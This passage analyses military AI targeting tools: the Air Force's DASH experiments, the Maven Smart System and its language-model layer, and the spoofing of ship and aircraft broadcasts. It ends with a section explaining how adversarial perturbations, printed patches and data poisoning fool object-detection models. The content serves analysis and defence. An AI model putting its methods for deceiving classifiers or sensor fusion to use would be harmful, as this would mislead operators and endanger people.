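| DASH, July 2026 | Recommending actions and courses of action | No figure | No figure |

In DASH 1, US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that the staff addressed twice as many problems with the tools and produced three times as many valid solutions. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the tools always came second. Having half the crews start with the tools would have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools.

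DASH 2 tested the Air Force's "match effectors" function. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews work without software, then wrote tools and revised them through 45-minute simulations. At the end, crews without tools competed against crews with them. This is the right comparison for decision support, because the Air Force intends people to work with the tools.

The published figures for DASH 2 are hard to reconcile. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the software took roughly eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, a factor of 120. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, gave a factor of 16 in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Claude counted ten options from the software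 and three from people, while Ohlund reported a thirty-fold increase in options. They may have been describing different tools or different parts of the task. For instance, a program can generate options in much less time than a crew needs to read them and choose one.

Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in one hour. That is about 300 options per problem, and with three minutes per problem, a crew would have 0.6 seconds to review each option. No crew could review them all, so the operators depended on the software's ranking. Whether the top few options are valid therefore matters more than the share of all options that are valid, but the Air Force has published no figure for how often the top few are valid.

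Some of the options were unusable. General Claude gave the example of a plan that proposed an infrared weapon although cloud would interfere with its sensor. In the assignment formula, this error amounts to a hit probability *p* that doesn't account for the weather, so the software can solve the formula correctly and still recommend an unsuitable weapon. General Claude attributed such errors partly to the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks. He expected a human to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future.

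Ohlund described the software's error rate as similar to people's. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* adds that in one case a single change to the algorithm "would have raised" validity from 70% to more than 90%, though this is a projection rather than a test result. If 70% of options are valid and errors are independent, a list of ten has a 97% chance of containing at least one invalid option.

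The tools also proposed options outside the crews' experience, such as sensors in space. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would have thought first of a reconnaissance aircraft, and that a space system might avoid putting an aircrew at risk. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Operators are least able to check unfamiliar options, even though these may be the most useful ones on the list.

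### The 97% and 48% figures

In DASH 3, which produced the most quoted result, six industry teams and one military team worked with US, Canadian and British operators to build tools that generate courses of action. In the official account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, Ohlund reported that the best machine solutions were 97% "viable and tactically valid". People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard.

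This compares the best machine with typical people. The Air Force has not published the other systems' scores, and picking the best system after the test overstates how well the machines performed. If seven equally good systems each produced 20 options, and each option had an 80% chance of being viable, the highest of the seven scores would average about 91% by luck alone. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but comparing the best machine with the best human crew would have been fairer.

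The sample may have been small, since the official account doesn't include the number of options or crews. If people produced 25 options and 12 were viable, the score would be 48%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 68%. The Air Force also didn't explain what counted as viable, who judged the options, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. Judges who know the source may be more lenient or more severe, and it would have been easy to hide it from them.

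The human operators worked under harder conditions than the AI tools. Ohlund later told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, that the organisers deliberately gave operators unfamiliar problems involving several services, put them under stress and allowed them one hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified substitutes for their normal systems and data.

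Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of weapon performance. Unlike the best software, people forgot or misremembered details under pressure. But the company with the 97% score had first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its tool could use. The speed figure excludes the time its staff spent on this. In a war, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the weapons, the rules or the commander's aims changed.

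DASH 3 also did little to test the weakness General Claude had described. Because the simulation was limited, organisers added the effects of weather by hand, such as a closed airfield or a delay. A tool could therefore score 97% without having to work out whether a weapon's sensor would function under cloud. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant outputs from a language model. That is encouraging, but observers under time pressure may notice an invented aircraft more easily than a slightly wrong fuel figure.

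The result is still useful evidence that software can search a well-prepared set of facts faster and more reliably than people who have just read it, but weak evidence that it plans better than an experienced staff working on a familiar problem. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

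The accounts of these experiments do not describe the tools' algorithms in any detail. The gains may come from trained models, from conventional optimisation or simply from putting data in one place, and a buyer would need to know which.

### The 2026 follow-ups

MASH tested whether tools from different companies could work in sequence. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, an official account by Henley, reports that the first tool recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked the means of doing it, and the third added the supporting forces and timing. An "orchestrator" from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Six industry teams and one military team took part, and Space Force personnel were among the operators for the first time.

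Connecting the tools lets the Air Force replace one without rebuilding the others, but it also lets errors accumulate. If three tools are each right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, the sequence is right 91% of the time. With tools that are each right 70% of the time, that falls to 34%. An operator who checks the output between steps could stop some of these errors, but each check uses some of the time the tools save.

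Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team could now complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier, though the team had also gained a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled the previous results (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

The next DASH took place in July 2026. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed as the crews worked. The laboratory's software measured runs in real time, with and without the companies' tools, so the Air Force should have comparable data, but the official account contains no speed or validity figures. Ohlund wants future experiments to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These are more realistic, but judges will find it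 harder to agree on what is "viable".

### How Maven Smart System works

Unlike the DASH tools, which are prototypes, Maven Smart System is already in use across the US armed forces. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone video with machine learning. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data analytics company, became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the fullest public description. It draws on official demonstrations, interviews, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents.

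The bottom layer is data. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown. The data include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, as well as information on friendly forces and supplies. Many of the older systems used incompatible formats, so staff used to carry information between them by hand, sometimes as printouts.

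Computer-vision models then search the images and video for possible targets. Each detection appears in a yellow box, and analysts are responsible for checking its label. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Because these models help detect and identify objects, the classifier problems described earlier, such as confident labels for unfamiliar types, apply to them too.

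The software places all this on one map. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the map replaced eight or nine separate systems. An operator can turn a detection into a target with a few clicks and send it into a workflow. This integration probably explains much of the time saved, and it requires no machine learning. It also lets a mistaken detection reach the next stage more easily, because staff no longer have to re-enter it and may have fewer chances to notice the error.

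For each target, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other means of attack. In public demonstrations, the operator compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. The demonstrations do not show how the ranking algorithm works. If it ranks options for each target separately, it could make the error in the example of aircraft X and Y and use up an aircraft that is needed more for another target. A ranking by time and fuel also assumes that the target is valid, since both numbers would be the same if the yellow box were around a school bus.

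### The language-model layer

The newest part of Maven uses large language models, which produce text and computer code in response to written requests. Palantir connects them to the system through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. One tool answers questions about uploaded documents, another lets users set up assistants with access to particular information and software, and a third lets staff without programming skills build functions that use a model. Another feature helps staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

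Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and that they help analysts interpret an opponent's intent and develop courses of action. Palantir has shown such use since 2023, at first to illustrate planned features. An analyst asks about the battlefield in ordinary language, receives several proposed plans and sends one forward from the same screen. In March 2026 the company described an assistant that took detections from drone sensors and recommended possible next steps.

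These uses carry different risks because an analyst can check a summary of a policy document against the original, but has no such reference for an interpretation of intent. A language model that receives only labels and positions also cannot detect whether the vision model mislabelled a truck. It may combine ten uncertain detections into one fluent paragraph that omits the uncertainty. This is an inference from the design, as no public test of Maven's language-model outputs has measured how often it happens.

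As of the CSIS account, Anthropic's model Claude had supplied this layer, but the Pentagon has ordered its removal after a contract dispute. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide technology on classified networks. Palantir says its software can work with any model, but a new model may respond differently to the same detections, so test results for the old one would not automatically apply.

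Other developers are pursuing similar tools. In June 2026, Tucker's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reported on one built from software agents, which carry out several steps of a task without a new request for each. Tucker also noted continuing concerns about how to govern them.

### Claims from the Iran war

The United States used Maven heavily in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. Stanley credited it with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, as Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported. This and the other prominent claims measure output or popularity:

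| Claim | Who made it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 | An assessment of Army exercises in 2023–24 | Output per person |
| Computer vision makes targeting ten times as fast, and language models five times faster again | An unnamed NGA official | Speed |
| 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours in Iran | Defense Department officials | Targets struck |
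| Users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September | James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official | Adoption |

None of these figures measures errors. To judge accuracy, an outside body would need a sample of detections with confirmed identities, the share of recommendations that staff rejected, and an investigation of strikes that hit the wrong object. The number of targets struck is a poor substitute because it includes wrongly identified buildings as well as correctly identified launchers.

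The speed claims are also hard to assess because nobody has published an estimate of how the campaign would have gone without Maven. Staff may have prepared many of the first days' targets before the war, and the number of available aircraft and weapons limits how many they can strike. The exercise comparison sets a small cell in 2023–24 against one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so it includes two decades of other improvements in sensors and communications. It also leaves out the people who built and maintained the software.

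CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. The time savings are plausible, since staff wasted hours moving data between systems. But to support the claim about rigour, CSIS describes how analysts validate labels and offers no data on how well they do it. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, a former senior defence official says that Stanley's demonstration gave viewers the false impression that AI was running the war. Palantir likewise says that people select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

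### Maven's programme status

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. This status gives a system its own place in the long-term defence budget. His memo ordered oversight to move from the NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office within 30 days and made the Army responsible for future contracts. Feinberg wrote that the change would bring "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". These would be valuable if the Pentagon published test results.

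The Pentagon signed a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024 and a year later raised its ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. The Tom's Hardware headline says $13 billion, but the article gives the contract figure as $1.3 billion. For the 2027 budget year, the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

Public reports do not settle whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. The memo allowed officials to change the timetable if a step would disrupt service to users, so a delay would not necessarily have broken the order. In *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, Vincent (2026) reported on 20 October that the Marine Corps had extended access to all its commands from 1 October. She described Maven's growing role but did not report that the transition was complete, and the Pentagon did not immediately answer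 her questions about the expansion. Wider licensing lets more people use the system but does not establish its budget status.

The Pentagon intends Maven to become central to a larger effort to connect all the services' sensors and forces. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide that effort and was not tracking progress toward specific goals. This is one of the few outside assessments of the programme Maven now belongs to, though the finding does not concern Maven's accuracy.

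### NATO, Ukraine and China

Tom's Hardware reports that NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025 and that US forces used Maven to supply target coordinates to Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine's own best-known battle management software, Delta, combines drone video and reports from units on a shared map. Its long use in a major war gives Ukrainian developers far more feedback than a two-week experiment could, but outsiders have little data to separate the software's contribution from that of the drones and crews.

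Less is public about Chinese systems. Chinese military writers describe a concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", in which networks and AI would find weak points in an opponent's forces and direct strikes at them. Such writing is evidence of what Chinese planners want, but not of which tools their units have or how well those tools work.

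## False signals and decoys

An opponent can distort a priority list without tampering with the software by controlling what the system's sensors and data feeds receive. This kind of deception works against any tracker or ranker, whether or not it uses machine learning, whereas adversarial perturbation and data poisoning specifically exploit trained models.

Position broadcasts are the easiest data to falsify. Ships send their identity, position and course over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and aircraft do the same over Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). Neither system verifies who sent a message. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) describes attackers injecting false messages and altering or suppressing genuine ones. Both systems also take their positions from satellite navigation, so a false satellite signal can make a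 ship broadcast a false position unintentionally.

### Hiding a real threat

In the earlier three-track example, track B ranked first with a score of 10, and the operator had time for two tracks. Suppose B now broadcasts an airliner's identity. The software is programmed with the assumption that 95% of harmless aircraft and 20% of hostile ones would send such a broadcast, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.21. The odds that B is hostile fall from 0.25 to 0.053, and the probability falls from 0.20 to 0.05.

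| Track | Probability hostile | Value at risk | Score before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 1 |
| B | 0.05 | 50 | 10 | 2.5 | 3 |
| C | 0.95 | 5 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 2 |

B drops from first to last and leaves the operator's list. If the broadcast is false and B's real probability is still 0.20, the operator now covers 54% of the expected loss instead of 78%. B also no longer gets the radio call or second sensor check that might have exposed the broadcast as false.

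The weak point is the assumption that only 20% of hostile aircraft would send a civil identity. If the figure were 80%, the ratio would be 0.84 and B's score would fall only to 8.7, so B would still rank first. Staff have to base this figure on how an opponent is likely to behave rather than on ordinary traffic, where few crews have a reason to send a false identity.

Ships can also hide by switching off their transponders. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Under the Radar* cites the *Oyang 77*, a South Korean fishing vessel that did so in 2019 while fishing illegally in Argentine waters. The resulting gap in a ship's record attracts attention, so some crews broadcast a false route instead. In 2023, public trackers showed more than 50 tankers sailing past the Cape of Good Hope and up the West African coast. Spire Maritime, a ship-tracking company, found that they were entering Venezuelan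 waters, probably to load oil in breach of sanctions. A nearby warship would still have detected them on radar, so a false route is most useful beyond radar range, where the broadcast may be the only source of a ship's position.

### Making a harmless object look dangerous

A false track with a 30% chance of being hostile and a value at risk of 50 would score 15, which would put it at the top of the original list and push A off. If the deception lasts until weapons are assigned, it also uses up ammunition. In the earlier example of three missiles and four interceptors, the best plan left an expected 3.9 points of missile value surviving. If the software counts a decoy as a fourth missile worth 10 points, it sends one interceptor at each object, and the expected surviving value of the real missiles rises to 6.0.

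Radar deception creates false echoes or changes real ones. On the night of 5–6 June 1944, British bombers dropped strips of metal foil over the English Channel to imitate an invasion fleet heading for a coast well away from the real landings in Normandy. Modern equipment can send altered copies of a radar's pulses back to it, so the radar shows an object where there is none.

A physical decoy is a real object that resembles something more important. During NATO's 1999 air campaign, Yugoslav forces set up dummy tanks and guns in Kosovo, and NATO aircraft bombed some of them. A decoy's track has the correct position and is wrong only in identity, so no check on position or motion will expose it.

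False AIS broadcasts can also make ships appear to act aggressively. In June 2021, AIS showed two NATO warships close to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while harbour webcams showed them in port at Odesa. The Irregular Warfare Initiative thinks Russia probably sponsored the deception and warns that a state could use a false track like this as a pretext for force.

Similar tracks can arise without anyone singling out a particular ship. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, reports that on 10 March 2026 satellite-navigation interference made ships off the United Arab Emirates appear to sail in straight lines toward the Strait of Hormuz. The tracking company MarineTraffic recognised the tracks as false partly because they did not match the ships' reported headings. A ship's heading normally comes from its compass, which satellite interference does not affect. Someone who invented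 the whole message could remove this clue by making the heading match the track.

### Borrowing another identity

In February 2026 Reuters reported that a large Chinese military drone had broadcast other aircraft's registration codes on at least 23 flights since August 2025. On flight-tracking sites it usually appeared as a Belarusian cargo jet, and sometimes as a British Typhoon fighter. On one flight it began as the Typhoon and changed identity three times in about 20 minutes. Software that accepted the latest broadcast would have changed the track's label from fighter to cargo aircraft mid-flight.

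Diplomats and analysts told Reuters that the false codes were unlikely to fully deceive military radars but could waste time in a conflict. Speed alone should have raised doubts, because a propeller-driven drone is much slower than the jets it was imitating. On one occasion the real Belarusian aircraft was also in the air, thousands of kilometres away. A system that checked only its own area would have missed the duplicate.

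China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions. Beijing has made the same accusation against the United States, claiming that US military aircraft used false civilian identities at least 100 times in one year, Liu reports in the *South China Morning Post*.

Two ships can also exchange identities. The Irregular Warfare Initiative reports that on 26 April 2020 the tanker *Giessel* swapped its AIS identity with a similar ship in the Gulf of Oman. The other ship stayed in place under the *Giessel*'s name while the real one probably loaded oil in Iran, and the two later swapped back. In a system that relies on AIS, this resembles the swapped tracks described earlier, because both tracks stay smooth and unbroken.

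A duplicate identity shows that something is wrong but not which position is false. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026), a repost of a South Korean news report, describes the Russian tanker *Pirop* appearing on 27 August 2026 in two places about 800 km apart. Analysts quoted in the report suspect an attempt to avoid Ukrainian drones as well as sanctions. An operator who deleted one of the two tracks without checking another sensor might delete the real ship's track.

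### Flooding the list

On the night of 24–25 July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped so much metal foil that false echoes filled the German radar screens. The British lost 12 of about 790 aircraft, far fewer than usual. Modern radars can reject much of this clutter because foil slows down almost immediately after it is dropped, but false tracks that move like aircraft are harder to remove.

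A false track can cause harm even if it deceives the operator only briefly. If ten false tracks rank above track B and each takes 30 seconds to dismiss, the operator reaches B after five minutes. In that time, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 75 km.

Satellite-navigation interference can corrupt hundreds of tracks at once. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) cites the shipping intelligence firm Windward, which found that interference disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli strikes on Iran. Some ships' reported positions were at airports or at a nuclear power plant. Armed forces use such interference to misdirect drones and missiles, so the ships were not the target. Software can easily reject a ship's reported position at an airport, but this doesn't reveal its true position. Operators therefore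 lost reliable positions for many neutral ships when they needed to distinguish them from hostile ones.

### When fusion helps and when it spreads the falsehood

Fusion helps when independent sensors disagree with the false data. Suppose a radar measurement of B's size fits a fighter better than an airliner, with a likelihood ratio of 9. This one measurement more than cancels the effect of the false broadcast, raising B's odds from 0.053 to 0.47, a probability of 32%, and its score to 16.

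Fusion makes matters worse when several feeds carry copies of one source. Suppose the same broadcast also arrives through a commercial tracking service and an ally's data link, and the software counts all three as independent:

| Evidence counted | Probability hostile | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| False broadcast, once | 5% | 2.5 |
| False broadcast once, and radar | 32% | 16 |
| False broadcast three times | 0.2% | 0.1 |
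| False broadcast three times, and radar | 2% | 1.0 |

In the last row, the radar evidence is as strong as before, but B stays at the bottom. The operator sees what appear to be three sources that agree and one that differs, although there are only two sources.

Covariance intersection, the cautious method for combining tracks whose errors may be related, doesn't protect against false reports. It relies on the uncertainty given with each input being correct, and a false report can come with any stated accuracy. A system that keeps conflict as a separate quantity, as Farrell's does, at least gives the operator a reason to investigate.

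Many other feeds depend on a platform's own satellite position. If a ship's navigation system places it 5 km from its true position, every track it shares will also be 5 km out, even if its radar works perfectly. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) reports that the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after its navigation system received false signals. Satellite signals also set many systems' clocks, so two sensors that seem independent may share a timing error.

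### Defences and their measured performance

| Defence | What it checks | Most useful against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation test | A report against the track's prediction | Sudden jumps | Slow drift, and false objects that move plausibly |
| Cumulative test | Many small discrepancies added together | Steady bias | Bias below its setting, and short attacks |
| Cross-sensor consistency | Reports from sensors that work differently | False positions and objects that don't exist | Objects that only one sensor can detect, and shared errors |
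| Signal authentication | Whether a message came from its stated source | Forged messages | Jamming, physical decoys, and genuine senders that lie |
| Source reliability weights | A source's record of agreement with others | A faulty or compromised source | Several sources that are wrong in the same way |

**Innovation tests.** Tracking software already calculates the innovation, the difference between a report and the track's prediction, so checking it takes little extra computation. But with 40 tracks updated every ten seconds, a gate that rejects 1% of true reports would produce more than two false alarms a minute if every rejection raised an alarm. Practical systems therefore wait for several rejected reports, or for several objects to show the same error, before raising one.

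Raymaker and colleagues analysed AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels, recorded between November 2024 and February 2025. They compared each ship's reported position with a Kalman filter's prediction, flagged impossible speeds and positions on land, and then looked for areas where many ships had problems at the same time. They found 31 persistent trouble spots, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of satellite-navigation spoofing. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the system flagged a median of less than 0.1% of vessels. The detection rate is unknown because there is no complete record of when spoofing happened, but 13 of the 31 areas matched incidents documented elsewhere.

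The low false-alarm rate comes from strict conditions. The method misses small displacements and short episodes, and deliberately excludes any problem that affects only one ship. It can therefore warn a navy that satellite navigation in an area is unreliable, but it is not designed to catch a single hostile ship reporting a false position. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar two-stage method and reports that ordinary data faults could still pass its filters in dense traffic.

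A vehicle can also check its satellite position against its own motion sensors, which radio signals do not affect. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) reports that one study of this approach achieved a low false-alarm rate but never tested its method on spoofed signals. Without a detection rate, a low false-alarm rate is weak evidence that a defence works, since a detector that never raised an alarm would have no false alarms. Researchers in another study, who used a Kalman filter's innovations (the differences between its predictions and the measurements), found it difficult to keep false alarms low.

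**Cumulative tests.** A slow drift can pass an innovation test because each accepted report moves the track a little towards the false position, so the next report again looks normal. A cumulative test keeps a running total *S* of the discrepancies. For each report it adds the standardised discrepancy *z*, subtracts an allowance *k*, and resets any negative total to zero:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *z* − *k*)

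The alarm sounds when *S* passes a limit. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4, a constant discrepancy of 0.8 adds 0.3 to *S* with each report and triggers the alarm at the 14th. A constant discrepancy of 0.5 or less never triggers it, as *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026) points out for attacks on clocks. Lowering the allowance would catch smaller discrepancies but cause more false alarms.

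A related test that looks for steady trends has the same weakness. *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026), a study of satellite-timed communication networks, reports that the test detected more than 95% of faster clock drifts within five minutes, with a false-positive rate of 0.8–0.9%. The test had a low chance of detecting very slow drifts in that time, so the paper recommends comparison with a local oscillator or a longer observation period.

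Cumulative tests can also check a sender's identity. Small flaws in a transmitter's electronics leave a fingerprint on its signal, which the sender cannot change by editing the message. In *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026) recorded AIS traffic in the Bosphorus in September 2026. They trained a neural network on 35 ships and tested it at least ten days later on runs of 50 messages, which take two to eight minutes to arrive. They simulated identity theft by labelling one ship's recorded signals with another ship's identity.

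| Test | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter not among the 35 known ships | 88.8% | 5.3% |
| Known ship claiming another known ship's identity | 98.4% | 4.9% |
| Unknown transmitter claiming the known ship it most resembles | 58.0% | 4.9% |

These results are strong for real signals, partly because the software adds up evidence across messages. With false alarms held at 5%, this method caught 85% of the runs from unknown transmitters, compared with 66% when the software judged messages one at a time. But at a false-alarm rate of 5.3%, sixty honest ships would produce about three false alarms every few minutes. Abdul Razak and colleagues estimate that reducing the rate to 1% would lower detection to about 64%, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight.

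The fingerprints also changed over time. With the threshold set during the original recording, the false-alarm rate rose to 20.9%. Resetting the threshold on recent traffic brought the rate back to about 5%, but this assumes that the recent traffic is genuine. An attacker who transmitted during the reset could raise the threshold. The trial used one receiver and did not include an opponent who could copy a fingerprint.

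A fingerprint identifies the sender of a message but doesn't show whether its contents are true, so whether the test detects a false position depends on the cause. The Irregular Warfare Initiative attributes the circular ship tracks seen at Shanghai in 2019 to hacked transponders, while Raymaker and colleagues treat such circles as a typical sign of satellite-navigation spoofing. Spoofing seems more likely because it needs only one source of interference to affect many ships. If that is right, the fingerprints would have been genuine and the test would not have detected the false positions.

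A defender can check the position claimed in a broadcast against where the signal came from. Several ground receivers can locate an aircraft from small differences in when its message reaches each of them. *Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025) describes this as an alternative to authenticating ADS-B, which would require changes to the protocol and to existing aircraft. However, the receivers need accurate clocks, and those that get their time from satellites are exposed to some of the same interference as satellite navigation. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) applies the idea to small drones by estimating the transmitter's position from signal strength. It then uses a normalised squared difference from the Kalman filter to test whether the broadcast position agrees with that estimate.

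Satellites can also detect ships' radio signals, including those of ships that do not broadcast on AIS. Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026), in *Pairing AIS with RF*, tested ways of matching these detections with AIS tracks. A simple method that chose the nearest track, allowing for time, found the right ship in 90.1% of cases with more than one candidate. Given a silent ship and a broadcasting one, it would also rate the silent ship as more suspicious about 90% of the time. A more elaborate statistical model did slightly worse on both tasks.

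Error rates in practice are likely to be higher. Grimm and colleagues used real AIS tracks from US waters but had to simulate the satellite detections. They also removed tracks with implausible speeds and split the rest wherever there was a long gap. Satellites of this kind pass only about every three hours, which is too infrequent to follow an attack but useful for checking who was in an area beforehand.

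For aircraft, *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) finds no global standard for validating transponder messages within the time that onboard systems allow. Physical decoys need a different check, such as comparing a camera image with a heat sensor's reading. A dummy tank with a convincing shape may lack a warm engine, but a real tank that has been parked for hours also lacks one.

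Signal authentication adds to each message a code that only the genuine sender can produce. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered it as a regular civilian service since 24 July 2025 (Fernandez Hernandez, 2025, *Galileo OSNMA*). In outdoor tests in Norway, receivers distinguished genuine navigation messages from altered ones, but the European Space Agency's account of the tests, *Galileo vs. spoofing*, gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

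Galileo's authentication service verifies the navigation message, which includes data on the satellites' orbits and clocks. A receiver also uses the signal's arrival time to calculate its position, so a genuine message rebroadcast with a delay could mislead it while still carrying a valid code. A separate service for authenticating the signal itself was due to begin testing in 2026. According to GeoConnexion's *New Galileo service adds another layer of protection against GNSS interference*, the existing service helps receivers detect spoofing but does not prevent it or protect against jamming.

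Authentication also offers little protection against an insider. A captured radar with valid codes can send false tracks that pass every check on the sender. AIS and ADS-B would have a similar problem if authentication were added, because a ship or aircraft with a valid code could still report a false position.

**Source reliability weights.** Software can give less weight to sources that often disagree with the rest. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) presents such a system for networks of vehicles and roadside sensors. The system estimates what each sensor should be able to detect, allowing for buildings and other obstacles, and compares this with what the sensor reports. A sensor loses trust if it reports a car in an empty street, but not if it misses a car behind a wall.

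In simulated city traffic, the system identified compromised sources with nearly 90% accuracy and removed 94% of the tracking error caused by the attacks. This is encouraging because the attackers had valid codes and moved their false objects realistically. However, a city junction is a favourable setting because several sensors cover the same street. Far out at sea, a single aircraft may be the only source for a track, so no other sensor can confirm or contradict it. Agreement among sources is also weak evidence that they are reliable if most of them repeat the same false data.

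Giving a source less weight also discounts its true reports. One simple method raises each likelihood ratio to the power of the source's weight, so a weight of 1 leaves the evidence unchanged and a weight of 0 removes it. If staff give civil broadcasts a weight of 0.2, the false airliner identity lowers B's score only from 10 to 7.7, and B stays in first place. But a real airliner that started with the same score would also drop only to 7.7, instead of 2.5. On a busy air route, the operator would have to check many more airliners to avoid missing one hostile aircraft.

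## Manipulated models and poisoned data

Besides using false signals and decoys, an opponent can attack a model in two ways. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model give a wrong output. Data poisoning corrupts the data that developers train a model on or that a language model looks up. Researchers have demonstrated both many times on computers but have run far fewer trials with physical objects outdoors.

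### Crossing the decision boundary

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each class. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, and a small change can move an image near that boundary into a different class. In an image with thousands of pixels, changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a large shift.

Take an invented classifier that multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds the results and labels the image "bomber" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and brightness runs from 0 to 100. One image scores 5. If every pixel changes by 1 in whichever direction lowers the score, the total falls by

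10,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 10

and the new score of −5 changes the label. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically move the score by √10,000 × 0.001, or 0.1, so the chosen change is about a hundred times as effective. For a track described by only ten numbers, the same reasoning gives an advantage of about three.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, but over short distances these behave much like flat ones. An attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and parameters. Without that knowledge, an attacker can try inputs and observe the outputs, or design the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one.

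### From a digital image to a physical object

Anyone who can alter an image inside a military system already has access to its data and could probably do more direct damage. In combat, an opponent usually controls only the object and its surroundings. A pattern printed to fool the model must then work despite the printer's limited colours, changing light, and a camera whose distance and angle the opponent doesn't choose.

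In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) measured how much of an attack's effect remains when a digital pattern is printed and used in the real world. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used but older object detector, on overhead pictures of cars. With full knowledge of the detector, they designed patterns to lower its confidence that a car was present. They tested these patterns on digital images, then printed the patterns and filmed three cars from about 40 m above a street and 60 m above a car park.

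| Test | Drop in confidence, pattern on the roof | Drop in confidence, pattern around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern, digital | 29% | 21% |
| Designed pattern, digital | 73% | 86% |
| Designed pattern, filmed in the street | 66–80% | 25–57% |
| Designed pattern, filmed in the car park | 25–79% | No figure |

The pattern around the car worked better than the roof pattern in computer tests, but the roof pattern worked better outdoors, which Woo and Lee attribute to its more consistent visibility from above. Training the patterns on simulated rain, fog and snow made them less effective at lowering confidence, even though it should have prepared them for real conditions.

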